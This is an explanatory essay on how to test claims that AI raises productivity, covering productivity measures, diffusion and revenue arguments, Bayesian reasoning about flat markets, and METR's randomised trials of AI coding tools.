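# Should powerful AI already show in the economy? How to test claims about AI and productivity

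## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now write software, draft contracts and answer customers' questions. These tools run on language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text. Their makers and many of their users say the tools let one person get much more done. Productivity is output per unit of input, and its growth is what raises living standards in the long run. If AI makes skilled workers far more productive, it should eventually change what people can buy, what they pay for it and whom firms hire. Anyone can look for those changes in public data without using the tools.

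Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made one such claim at a banking conference in July 2025. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), Altman first reports that scientists were telling OpenAI they were two or three times as productive, and programmers ten times. Later in the talk, Altman states the programmers' figure as fact, calling it amazing that a programmer "is now ten times more productive".

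If that is right, an outsider with no access to companies' internal records should be able to see the effects. Altman guesses that the world wants a hundred or even a thousand times more software, and that a programmer who writes ten times as much might earn three times as much. If pay triples while output rises tenfold, the labour cost of each program falls to three tenths of what it was, so either prices fall or software companies' profits grow. The industry would need ten times as many programmers if buyers took a hundred times as much software, but only a fifth of today's number if they took twice as much. Unless programmers work much less, something in the public record has to change a lot. That is why the programmer Mike Judge, quoted in *I've got your shovelware right here* (Searls, 2025), asked where the flood of new software was.

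Altman put no date on the hundredfold demand, and he conceded that society would need years to absorb AI even if the technology stopped improving immediately. Claims have since grown larger. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) relays accounts from executives at companies that use AI heavily. They describe a few teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive within a year, though their companies have seen no general boom.

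### Five links from a test score to a national statistic

Several steps lie between a capable tool and a change in public data. The argument that powerful AI should already show in the economy depends on all of them.

1. High test scores mean faster real tasks. A model that does well on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, also helps a working programmer to mend a real fault sooner.
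2. Faster tasks mean more final output. The hours saved on writing code turn into more finished programs.
3. More output reaches buyers, as lower prices, larger quantities or new products.
4. Enough firms adopt the tool, and use it for enough of their work.
5. The total is large enough to appear in statistics.

The argument fails if any link fails. It can also fail through cumulative losses, because each link may pass on only part of the gain that reached it.

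Researchers have terms for some of the points at which a gain from AI can be lost. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimate exposure, the amount of time that current models could save workers on a task. Their method simulates a worker doing the task with a chatbot and accounts for the time saved at each step. Exposure is only a potential saving, and Wan and colleagues note that high exposure guarantees neither higher productivity nor lost jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) examine the step from faster tasks to final output. They use the term pass-through for the part of a gain in coding that survives into finished software. They treat code as an intermediate product, which someone usually has to review before the firm can release anything.

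Whether buyers notice depends on who keeps the gain. A law firm that drafts a contract in one hour instead of four may bill the client for one hour. Or it may charge the old fee, in which case the client sees no change and the firm's profits rise.

A firm can adopt a tool and gain little from it. *Position* (2026) lists human and organisational reasons for this, including the firm's structure and individual workers' abilities and incentives to use the tool. It also recalls the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

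The last link depends on how much of the economy is affected. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that occupations related to mathematics and coding make up 3.5% of US jobs. If people in those jobs produce as much on average as other workers, and they double their output while everyone else's stays the same, national output rises by 3.5%. Spread over five years, that is about 0.7 percentage points a year, which is enough for a statistician to notice but easy to confuse with an upswing in the business cycle.

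No model with validated parameters yet covers the whole chain from technical capability to changes in society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies this as a gap in the field and notes that even the step from coding ability to developers' productivity is hard to model. So two people can agree about what AI will be able to do and still expect very different economies. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) trace most of the disagreement among the experts in their study to beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it to views on how fast AI will progress.

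### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability claim | A statement about what a technology can do | "This tool makes programmers ten times as productive." |
| Task-level gain | How much faster or better one piece of work gets done with the tool | A programmer mends a fault in one hour instead of two. |
| Final output | What customers receive, as opposed to intermediate work such as lines of code | A released accounting program |
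| Visible market effect | A change in prices, quantities, revenue, hiring or pay that an outsider can observe in public data | The usual fee for a simple will falls by half. |
| Bottleneck | A slow step, often human, that limits total output however fast the other steps become | One senior engineer must approve every change to the code. |
| Elasticity of substitution | A number for how easily one input replaces another; near zero means both are needed | Near zero for code and review, if unreviewed code is useless |
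| Diffusion | The spread of a technology across people and firms, including how intensively they use it | More law firms buy a drafting tool, and their lawyers go from weekly to hourly use. |
| Adoption lag | The time between a tool becoming available and firms gaining from it | A tool goes on sale in 2024, and a bank first saves money with it in 2027. |
| General-purpose technology | A technology that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions | Electricity |
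| Baseline | What would have happened without the technology | App releases were already growing by 5% a year, so only growth above 5% can count. |
| Leading indicator | A measure that moves early in a change | The number of programmers who use the tool every day |
| Lagging indicator | A measure that moves late in a change | National output per hour |

A capability on its own is only potential. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) contrasts this with productivity, which it treats as something organisations and institutions have to achieve.

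Many public figures blur these levels. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that AI writes 80% of the company's code, and The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* gives two readings of the number. AI tools may have written 80% of the lines that went into the company's software, or they may have had some part in 80% of the coding work, perhaps no more than autocomplete. Only the first reading is close to a claim about productivity, and even that is about lines of code rather than anything customers buy.

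Simon Willison, a programmer and an enthusiast for AI-assisted development, is more careful about the levels. He estimates that AI makes him two to five times as productive at typing code, but says that this is a small part of a software engineer's job, and he has never found claims of a tenfold gain convincing. If typing code took up a fifth of a programmer's week and a tool did it instantly, the programmer could finish only a quarter more work, because the rest would take as long as before.

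### Two measures of productivity

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes two official measures of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with all measured inputs combined, both labour and capital such as machines and software. TFP growth is therefore the part of output growth that growth in those inputs does not account for.

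The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* explains the two with imaginary companies that dig trenches. Alice's company digs a mile a day by hand with ten people. Bob's digs the same mile with two people and an excavator, so its labour productivity is five times as high. But the excavator costs as much as eight more workers, so the two companies have the same total factor productivity (TFP). Carlos's company also has two people and an excavator but digs a mile and a half a day, so its TFP is higher than Bob's. The extra half mile might come from better scheduling or training, or from something nobody has measured.

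For changes over time, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* gives an approximate relation between the two:

growth in labour productivity ≈ growth in TFP + (capital's share × growth in capital per hour worked) + (labour's share × growth in the skill and experience of the workforce)

The shares are the parts of the value of output that go to capital and to labour. Suppose capital's share is 0.4 and firms buy enough computers in a year to raise capital per hour by 5%. Labour productivity then rises by 2%, even if TFP and workers' skills stay the same. A boom in data centres could therefore raise output per hour without any gain in TFP. A rise in TFP would not be enough to show that AI was the cause, because this leftover also includes gains from better management and economies of scale.

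Some of the counting rules matter for AI. Hours worked include coffee breaks, so if AI lets a programmer finish early and she spends the rest of the afternoon chatting in the office, neither output nor hours change. For the business sector as a whole, output means value added, which is sales minus the energy, materials and services that went into them. If a firm sells $1 million more but pays $1 million more for AI services to do it, its value added stays the same, and any gain is counted under the AI supplier.

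### Estimating the baseline

Researchers have to estimate the baseline, because no one can observe what would have happened without the technology. Much of the evidence on AI at work comes from two study designs.

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which workers get the tool, then compare them with the workers who don't. Because only chance separated the two groups at the start, the workers without the tool serve as the baseline.

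An event study tracks a measure, such as a firm's monthly software releases or its share price, before and after a dated event, such as the day the firm bought an AI tool. Researchers use the earlier trend, often together with the trend at firms the event did not affect, to estimate what would have happened without the event. The results can be misleading if something else changed at about the same time.

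### Useful now, automating rapidly now, transforming later

People who argue about AI's economic effects often have different claims in mind, and evidence that bears on one may hardly touch another.

The most modest claim is that AI is useful now. At the conference, Altman said that a program to control the lights and music at home, which would once have taken days, took five minutes with a model that OpenAI had not yet released. That is a real benefit to one person, but nobody bought or sold the program, and if Altman would otherwise have hired a programmer, it reduced recorded spending on software. National statistics therefore provide little evidence about usefulness. Better evidence comes from randomised trials of single tasks and from whether people keep using a tool or paying for it.

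A much stronger claim is that AI is automating work rapidly now. For that to be true, AI must already be taking over work in some trade fast enough to change how much the trade produces, what it charges or how many people it employs. The five links test this claim. Evidence for it must be current and come from final output and visible market effects in the trades where the tools are supposed to be strongest. A high benchmark score supports only the start of the chain, and user satisfaction is evidence that the tools are useful, which is a weaker claim.

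The claim that AI will transform the economy later covers a very wide range of forecasts. Wan and colleagues compare two. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add roughly 0.9 to 1.6% to gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output, over a decade. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could enable growth of 10 to 20% every year. Ten years at 10% would leave an economy about 2.6 times its starting size. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use separate scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*.

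Today's productivity figures are weak evidence for or against such forecasts. More relevant evidence includes the trend in AI's abilities, the speed of diffusion, the record of earlier general-purpose technologies and what investors are willing to bet. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that general-purpose technologies, unlike ordinary innovations, add to productivity growth for many years, so an early measurement could miss most of the effect.

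Someone can consistently believe in a later transformation and doubt rapid automation now. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute), counts even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, and expect the pace of change to depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt than on how quickly the models improve.

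Others look for a threshold. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) tie the economic effect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to how well AI agents coordinate as well as to their individual skill. On this view, an economy could change little while individual agents improve a great deal, and then change quickly. Imas expects the effects to appear in wages before employment or market structure, which would make wages the leading indicator.

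## What missing market effects say about AI's abilities

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, looked for evidence of the claim that AI would make programmers ten times as productive. He reasoned that such a large effect should be visible, just as an elephant walking through snow should leave tracks, an image he borrowed from the baseball statistician Bill James. He relied mainly on two then-recent studies of coding assistants. One, of 800 programmers, found little improvement and more bugs. The other found a 26% gain for junior developers and only marginal gains for senior ones. Marcus took these results as evidence of a modest improvement.

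Programmers switched to much better tools long ago, so those numbers are out of date. They were also gains on individual tasks, which researchers can measure long before customers notice a difference. But people now make the same argument about prices, hiring and revenue, where effects take longer to appear.

### The inference and its premises

Suppose someone says that AI can replace bookkeepers, and a sceptic looks for the tracks. The sceptic's reasoning, with every premise stated, goes like this:

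1. If the claim is true, AI does all of a bookkeeper's work, equally well and for much less than a bookkeeper's wage.
2. Firms want cheaper bookkeeping, so many of them would buy it.
3. They could start using it within months.
4. By now, then, bookkeepers' fees, jobs or pay would have changed enough for an outsider to see.
5. None of these has changed.
6. So the claim is false.

If the premises hold, it follows only that AI does not do *all* of the work as well and as cheaply as people do. An AI that does 60% of a bookkeeper's tasks, or does all of them at twice the cost, could leave the market largely unchanged.

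Most people agree that firms like saving money, but they usually disagree about how quickly firms could start. Someone who believes the claim can accept that the market is flat and answer that new technologies always take years to spread.

### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls the diffusion explanation "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. Patel thinks that AI has yet to provide much value outside coding because the models lack the necessary abilities, and that talk of diffusion hides this.

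The argument rests on a comparison with hiring. A new employee needs months to learn how a company works, while an AI could read all its messages and shared files in minutes. Employers also find it hard to tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive. A firm that had found one good AI worker could run more copies of it. Companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, so they should take on human-like AI even faster. Patel expects they would then spend trillions of dollars a year on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for.

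Patel quotes a similar comparison by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes points out that highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately, and that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) uses "AGI" to mean a system that can autonomously do what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running companies, doing research and learning new skills. Byrnes says no such system exists yet, and writes that if a current language model is asked to found a company and run it for years, "it will crash and burn".

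Byrnes describes how fast a future AI would spread. Patel uses this description to test present AI, arguing that since it has not spread that fast, it isn't yet the kind of worker Byrnes has in mind.

Commenters on an earlier essay, *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, debated whether AI's entry into the economy can be compared to an immigrant's. One said that the forecast depends on the comparison chosen, because a new technology takes decades to spread through an economy, while an educated and enterprising immigrant can integrate in months or weeks. Another asked whether the median immigrant integrates that fast, since someone who is running an important desk at a bank soon after arriving is an extreme exception.

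Byrnes specifies skilled and experienced people, which partly answers that objection. But even highly skilled immigrants join firms that already have contracts, insurance, payroll and managers for human workers. Many firms have no equivalent for an AI that acts on its own, and someone has to decide who is liable when it makes a mistake.

A third commenter in the same discussion, who runs the website Gwern.net, distinguishes AI that assists a worker from AI that replaces one. Artists may need decades to learn everything a digital drawing tool can do for them, but their customers can switch to an image generator in minutes. The commenter had been asking human artists about decorative capital letters, a job that might have cost thousands of dollars and taken months, but dropped the plan the same night image generators became good enough. One person controlled the whole purchase and no colleague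 had to change anything, which would not be true of a hospital replacing its billing staff.

### The revenue arithmetic

Knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Patel wrote in December 2025 that AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or about one ten-thousandth of what it would be if the models were as capable as those workers.

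That was too low even then. One ten-thousandth of $10 trillion to $50 trillion in wages is $1 billion to $5 billion. The $50 trillion figure comes from Patel's later interview with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (early 2026). It appears to cover all workers, so using it favours Patel's case. In the same interview, Amodei puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 to $10 billion at the end of 2025, so Anthropic alone had already passed the level that Patel's figure implied for the whole industry.

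Revenue was much higher by late 2026. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of about $81 billion as of 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI ended November at $50 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). The table shows the ratio of the wages to the revenue. For illustration, its second row uses an assumed round figure of $20 billion for OpenAI in December 2025.

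| Date and companies | Annualised revenue | Wages ÷ revenue, if wages are $10 trillion | Wages ÷ revenue, if wages are $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, Anthropic alone | $10 billion | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI | $30 billion | about 330 | about 1,700 |
| Late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI | $131 billion | about 76 | about 380 |

When Patel wrote, the gap was closer to three orders of magnitude than four. A year later, it was about two to two and a half orders of magnitude. Patel expected AI models to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. In 2026, two companies passed the first hundred billion, at an annual rate.

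Much of Patel's conclusion still holds after the correction. Customers were paying the two companies between 0.3% and 1.3% of the wages in question, less than one would expect if AI could do nearly all knowledge work at close to a human price.

But AI's work might sell for far less than a human's. If AI could do all of that work and competition pushed its price down to a tenth of the wage, the industry would earn $1 to $5 trillion, still at least seven times the $131 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI took in. At a hundredth of the wage, it would earn $100 to $500 billion, a range that includes the two companies' revenue. So revenue alone can't rule out an AI that is both very capable and very cheap. Employment and pay could, because firms that bought a worker's entire output for a hundredth of the wage would have little reason to keep paying the worker.

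### What AI companies' revenue can show

Revenue is nevertheless one of the better early indicators, because continued payment for a tool is stronger evidence of its value than praise in a survey. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that 11,900 Anthropic customers each spend more than $100,000 a year, at least as much as a well-paid employee costs.

Anthropic's revenue has also grown very fast. In the interview with Patel, Amodei says that it went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 or $10 billion in 2025. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. If revenue had grown from $10 billion at a tenfold annual rate, it would have reached about $68 billion by the end of October, but it reached $81 billion. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei* says that revenue predictions for both companies have consistently been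 too low.

These figures are annualised, and for a fast-growing company they run well ahead of what customers have paid over the past year. Landymore explains that OpenAI combines its income from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. Anthropic's actual revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). Four quarters at that level would total $67 billion.

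One company's revenue is also a poor guide to what AI in general can do. OpenAI's annualised revenue barely moved in October and November. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, links the stall to OpenAI's newest model, and Landymore adds that customers had not increased their spending. Yet Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone. Someone watching only OpenAI might have concluded that demand for AI had levelled off, but some of it may have gone to a competitor. Anthropic's growth may not last either. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, notes that the company's own filing warns of a sharp slowdown.

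Revenue measures what customers spend on AI, which is a cost to them. One firm might pay $1 million and save $5 million, while another might pay the same amount, save nothing and cancel the next year. Both add $1 million to Anthropic's sales in the first year. Rising revenue shows that buyers expect a benefit, and renewals suggest that they found one, but neither measures how much more the buyers produced.

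### What else could keep a market flat

Amodei, whose company sells the product, disagrees with Patel about diffusion, saying in the interview that AI spreads much faster than earlier technologies, "but not infinitely fast". A developer can set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in almost no time. But a large company has to get it through legal, security and compliance checks, persuade its leaders to spend perhaps $50 million, and then organise the rollout to 3,000 developers. Small start-ups adopt it many months earlier.

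That is good evidence for a delay of months, and perhaps of a year or two in slow-moving firms. It doesn't show that present AI could replace most office workers if legal review were faster, and Amodei doesn't claim that it could. He tells Patel that he doesn't believe we are "basically at AGI", and that if we had what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", everyone in the room would know it. So Amodei and Patel disagreed less about the abilities of AI in early 2026 than their quarrel suggests.

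Ethan Mollick, the management professor who relayed executives' accounts of tiny teams with enormous gains, looks for the obstacle inside firms. Much of what a company's employees know is unwritten, such as who really has to approve a discount or why an odd step in billing must never be skipped, so an AI could read every file and still not find out. Microsoft's *AI at work redesign first then AI just works* reports that Mollick has also argued in The Economist that the main bottleneck is IT rules, cautious procedures and the urge to fit AI into existing structures. Microsoft sells AI to these firms, so it has a commercial reason to favor an explanation that places the problem in the firms rather than in the models.

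Patel could answer that new employees don't know the unwritten rules either, but they learn them on the job. In the interview he describes trying to use language models for simple jobs, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. The models do perhaps seven-out-of-ten work, but he can't coach them over time as he would an employee, so he still hires people. In the essay he gives the example of a biologist judging whether a dot on a slide is a certain type of cell. An AI company could train a model to do that, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a separate training programme for every such task would cost more than it was worth.

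Mollick points to undocumented knowledge in the firm and Patel to a model's inability to learn on the job, but they may partly be describing the same problem. One way to tell whether the AI or the firm is the obstacle is to imagine a skilled human contractor in the AI's place, with the same files and permissions. If the contractor would work out the unwritten rules in a few weeks and then do the job well, the AI lacks an ability. If the security department would lock the contractor out too, the obstacle is the firm. Both can happen in one company, and then a better model would remove only part of the delay.

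An AI can fall far short of a full worker and still be worth a lot of money. Amodei thinks present methods may be enough to generate trillions of dollars in revenue even if models never learn on the job as people do. Patel himself makes an exception for coding. A tool that saved every knowledge worker 5% of their time would be worth $500 billion a year on a wage bill of $10 trillion, without replacing any of them. The absence of trillions in AI revenue is therefore strong evidence that AI can't yet fully replace an employee, but only weak evidence that it isn't a useful assistant.

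"As good as a person" is also an imprecise standard because some workers are worth far more than others. Patel points out that the very best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work. Comparing AI with the median worker will therefore overstate what AI can earn, and AI's effect could grow abruptly once it matches the best.

Models also improve while researchers are collecting the data. In early 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models sped up work by 15 to 20% in total, compared with about 5% six months earlier. This was his personal view, not a measurement, but if it is roughly right, the effect would have been very hard to detect in a study of the earlier period, and three or four times as large by the time the study was published. Marcus's argument is a weaker guide to the present for the same reason, because a flat market in 2026 is mainly evidence about the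 tools that firms had time to buy, learn to use and put to work before the measurements began.

### How much a flat market should change a belief

Replies like these make a flat market less surprising, and probability theory can say how much that matters. A person's odds on a claim are the probability that it is true against the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule says how to update them:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

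Suppose we start with even odds, 1:1, on the claim that AI can already do all of a bookkeeper's work cheaply, and then find that bookkeepers' fees and jobs have not changed. If the probability of seeing no change is 0.1 when the claim is true and 0.9 when it is false, the new odds are 0.1:0.9, or 1:9. The probability that the claim is true has fallen from 50% to 10%.

Now suppose that firms need a couple of years to change their bookkeeping. A flat market is then quite likely even if the claim is true, with a probability of, say, 0.7. The odds that the claim is true fall only to 7:9, or a probability of about 44%. The same flat market is now very weak evidence against the claim, because it is nearly as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

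People who start with different odds will still end with different ones. Someone who started at 9:1 in favour of the claim would end at even odds in the case without a lag, and at 7:1 in the case with one.

Expecting a lag also makes an early market effect weaker evidence for the claim. If the market has only a 0.3 chance of moving so soon when the claim is true, compared with 0.1 when it is false, then a visible change raises even odds to 3:1. Without the lag, it would raise them to 9:1. So someone who believes the claim but expects a long delay can't count an early boom as overwhelming proof.

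How much a missing effect counts against the claim depends on how soon the effect was due. Suppose a defender of the claim says that, if it is true, the chance of a flat market is 0.7 after one year, 0.4 after two and 0.1 after three. Suppose also that the chance stays at 0.9 if the claim is false. If the market stays flat, the odds on the claim are 7:9 after one year, 4:9 after two and 1:9 after three. A flat market is therefore weak evidence against the claim after one year and much stronger evidence after three. But if the defender keeps saying 0.7 however much time has passed, the odds stay at 7:9, and further waiting never counts against the claim. Anyone who explains a missing effect by a lag therefore has to say when the lag will end.

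Amodei comes close to doing this. He says trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after the "country of geniuses" exists, and that he could stretch this to five years, though he is sceptical that it would take so long. But in early 2026 he had only a hunch, which he rated at about 50/50, that such AI was one to two years away, or perhaps one to three. Together, these guesses put the trillions anywhere between early 2028 and early 2034, and if the AI arrives late, the deadline moves with it. His prediction would be firmer if he fixed both dates in advance and said how anyone could tell, without looking at revenue, that the AI had arrived.

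### When may someone redefine AGI?

Sceptics can also change what they count as AGI. AI companies have repeatedly built systems that can do what people once thought sufficient for AGI, but the expected economic upheaval did not follow. Sceptics then said that AGI must require something more, which enthusiasts call moving the goalposts.

Patel admits that he has changed his mind about what AI must be able to do to automate knowledge work, and he defends the change. If he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work, but it did not. By the time of Gemini 3, researchers had made great progress on general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning, each of which had once looked like the last obstacle. Patel concludes that he had underestimated what jobs involve. In the interview, he similarly recalls that three years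 earlier Amodei had predicted systems that would be hard to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agrees that the prediction came true, but he had assumed that such a system would also automate large parts of office work.

This kind of revision is reasonable because Patel's goal hasn't changed. He defines AGI as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge work jobs. He revises his theory of which abilities would be enough to get there, and a failed prediction is a good reason to do that. It would be different if he had kept the theory and raised the goal to 99% of jobs.

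Patel is less careful in one passage of the essay, where he writes that the absence of trillions in revenue shows that his earlier definition of AGI was too narrow. If AGI had to earn trillions by definition, low revenue would prove that it had not arrived, and nobody could use the market as evidence about what the models can do.

To avoid that circular reasoning, the reviser has to name the missing ability in a way that people can test without consulting the market. Patel suggests one in the interview by asking when an AI that has worked with him for six months will be as good as a video editor who has done the same. An employer could run that test in half a year, regardless of AI companies' sales.

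Patel also predicts that in 2030, after much progress on this ability, he will be saying that AGI still needs "X, Y, and Z". He may be right, but neither a sceptic who can always name another missing ability nor a believer who can always predict a longer lag can be proved wrong. If AI passes the six-month test, Patel should be willing to say how many years of flat markets after that would show that slow diffusion was the obstacle.

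## Whether high test scores mean faster work

A programmer who fixes a bug in a large program has to understand the bug report, find the cause, change the code without breaking anything else and persuade a colleague to accept the change. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding models, covers the middle of that job. The model gets a real program and a description of a bug, and automatic tests check its fix. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 1.96% in late 2023 to above 70% in May 2025. The later score comes from a version whose tasks people had vetted, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the improvement was still very large.

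A repair can pass the tests and still be unusable. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, studied repairs that had passed SWE-bench's tests. METR's *Notas de investigación*, a list of its research notes, reports that the programs' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would have rejected roughly half. So if a model passes 80% of the tests, only about 40% of its repairs may be good enough to use. A maintainer's comments might help fix some of the rejected repairs, but writing them would take the maintainer's time.

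The gap comes partly from how people build benchmarks. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that researchers want to run benchmarks quickly and often, which limits the tests to "clean" tasks with a definite end. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds that designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, not to compare models with people, and that companies sometimes train a model for the test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in one collection METR uses have published solutions, which the models have almost certainly seen in training.

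Whether an unreliable tool saves time depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a job takes four hours by hand, and that briefing the tool and checking its work takes one hour. If the work is good, the job is finished; if not, the programmer starts again. With a probability *p* of success, the average time in hours is

1 + (1 − *p*) × 4

At a 50% success rate, the job takes three hours on average, compared with four by hand. At 20%, it takes 4.2 hours, which is slower than working without the tool. The break-even success rate is the checking time divided by the time by hand, which here is one hour divided by four, or 25%. An expert who could do the same job by hand in two hours needs the tool to succeed half the time to break even.

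### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

METR ran its best-known experiment on such experts. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of open-source software, meaning anyone can read the code and propose changes. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions.

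The developers listed 246 real jobs that needed doing, which took two hours on average. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Because the developers listed the jobs before the toss, they could not make AI look better by splitting one job into three or writing longer code.

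The researchers measured the change in completion time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Jobs took an estimated 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. This is fairly good evidence that the tools slowed these developers down, but the interval is too wide to estimate the size of the slowdown precisely.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. A job that would have taken 100 minutes by hand took about 119 with AI, but the developers thought it had taken 80. Outside experts were also wrong. Economists predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

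Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. Inexperience may have contributed, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, describes repeatedly fixing the same small breaches of coding style, many of which a stored instruction to the model would have prevented. The participant also says the models had improved a lot since February. The trial ended in June 2025, and the models it used are now several generations old.

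### When developers won't work without AI

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

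METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because developers had to do half of their jobs without AI. Many no longer wanted to, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back jobs they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the jobs that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any single job had taken.

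An experiment can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out a few jobs. Suppose AI cuts eight of a developer's jobs from two hours each to 1.9, and two others from 20 hours each to two. Over all ten jobs, the work falls from 56 hours to about 19. If the developer leaves the two long jobs out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 5%. But the saving over all ten jobs may be overstated, because the developer might never have spent 20 hours on either long job without AI.

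METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the same data and estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on jobs that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These gains are modest even where developers expected large ones, though the data cover only the jobs that developers submitted and leave out the most extreme cases.

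METR has since tried giving everyone AI and varying the model. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to give up AI, so people had less reason to refuse to take part. But the baseline was an older model instead of unaided work, and the task was much like a benchmark, with a single goal that could be graded by timing the script.

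Evidence from inside an AI company has a similar limitation. After examining Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and that it is unclear how far the result applies to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

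### Experiments that found gains

Earlier experiments mostly found that AI helped. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers built a simple web server as quickly as they could, some with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Becker and colleagues put the speed-up from Copilot at 56%, but they object that the task was unlike most programming and probably resembled much of the model's training data.

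Other researchers studied people doing their ordinary work. Quispe and Xu summarise two of the best-known results. Brynjolfsson and co-authors found that customer-support workers' productivity rose by 14 to 15% on average, and by 34% for novices. Cui and co-authors found that programmers' output rose by 26%, with larger gains for recent hires.

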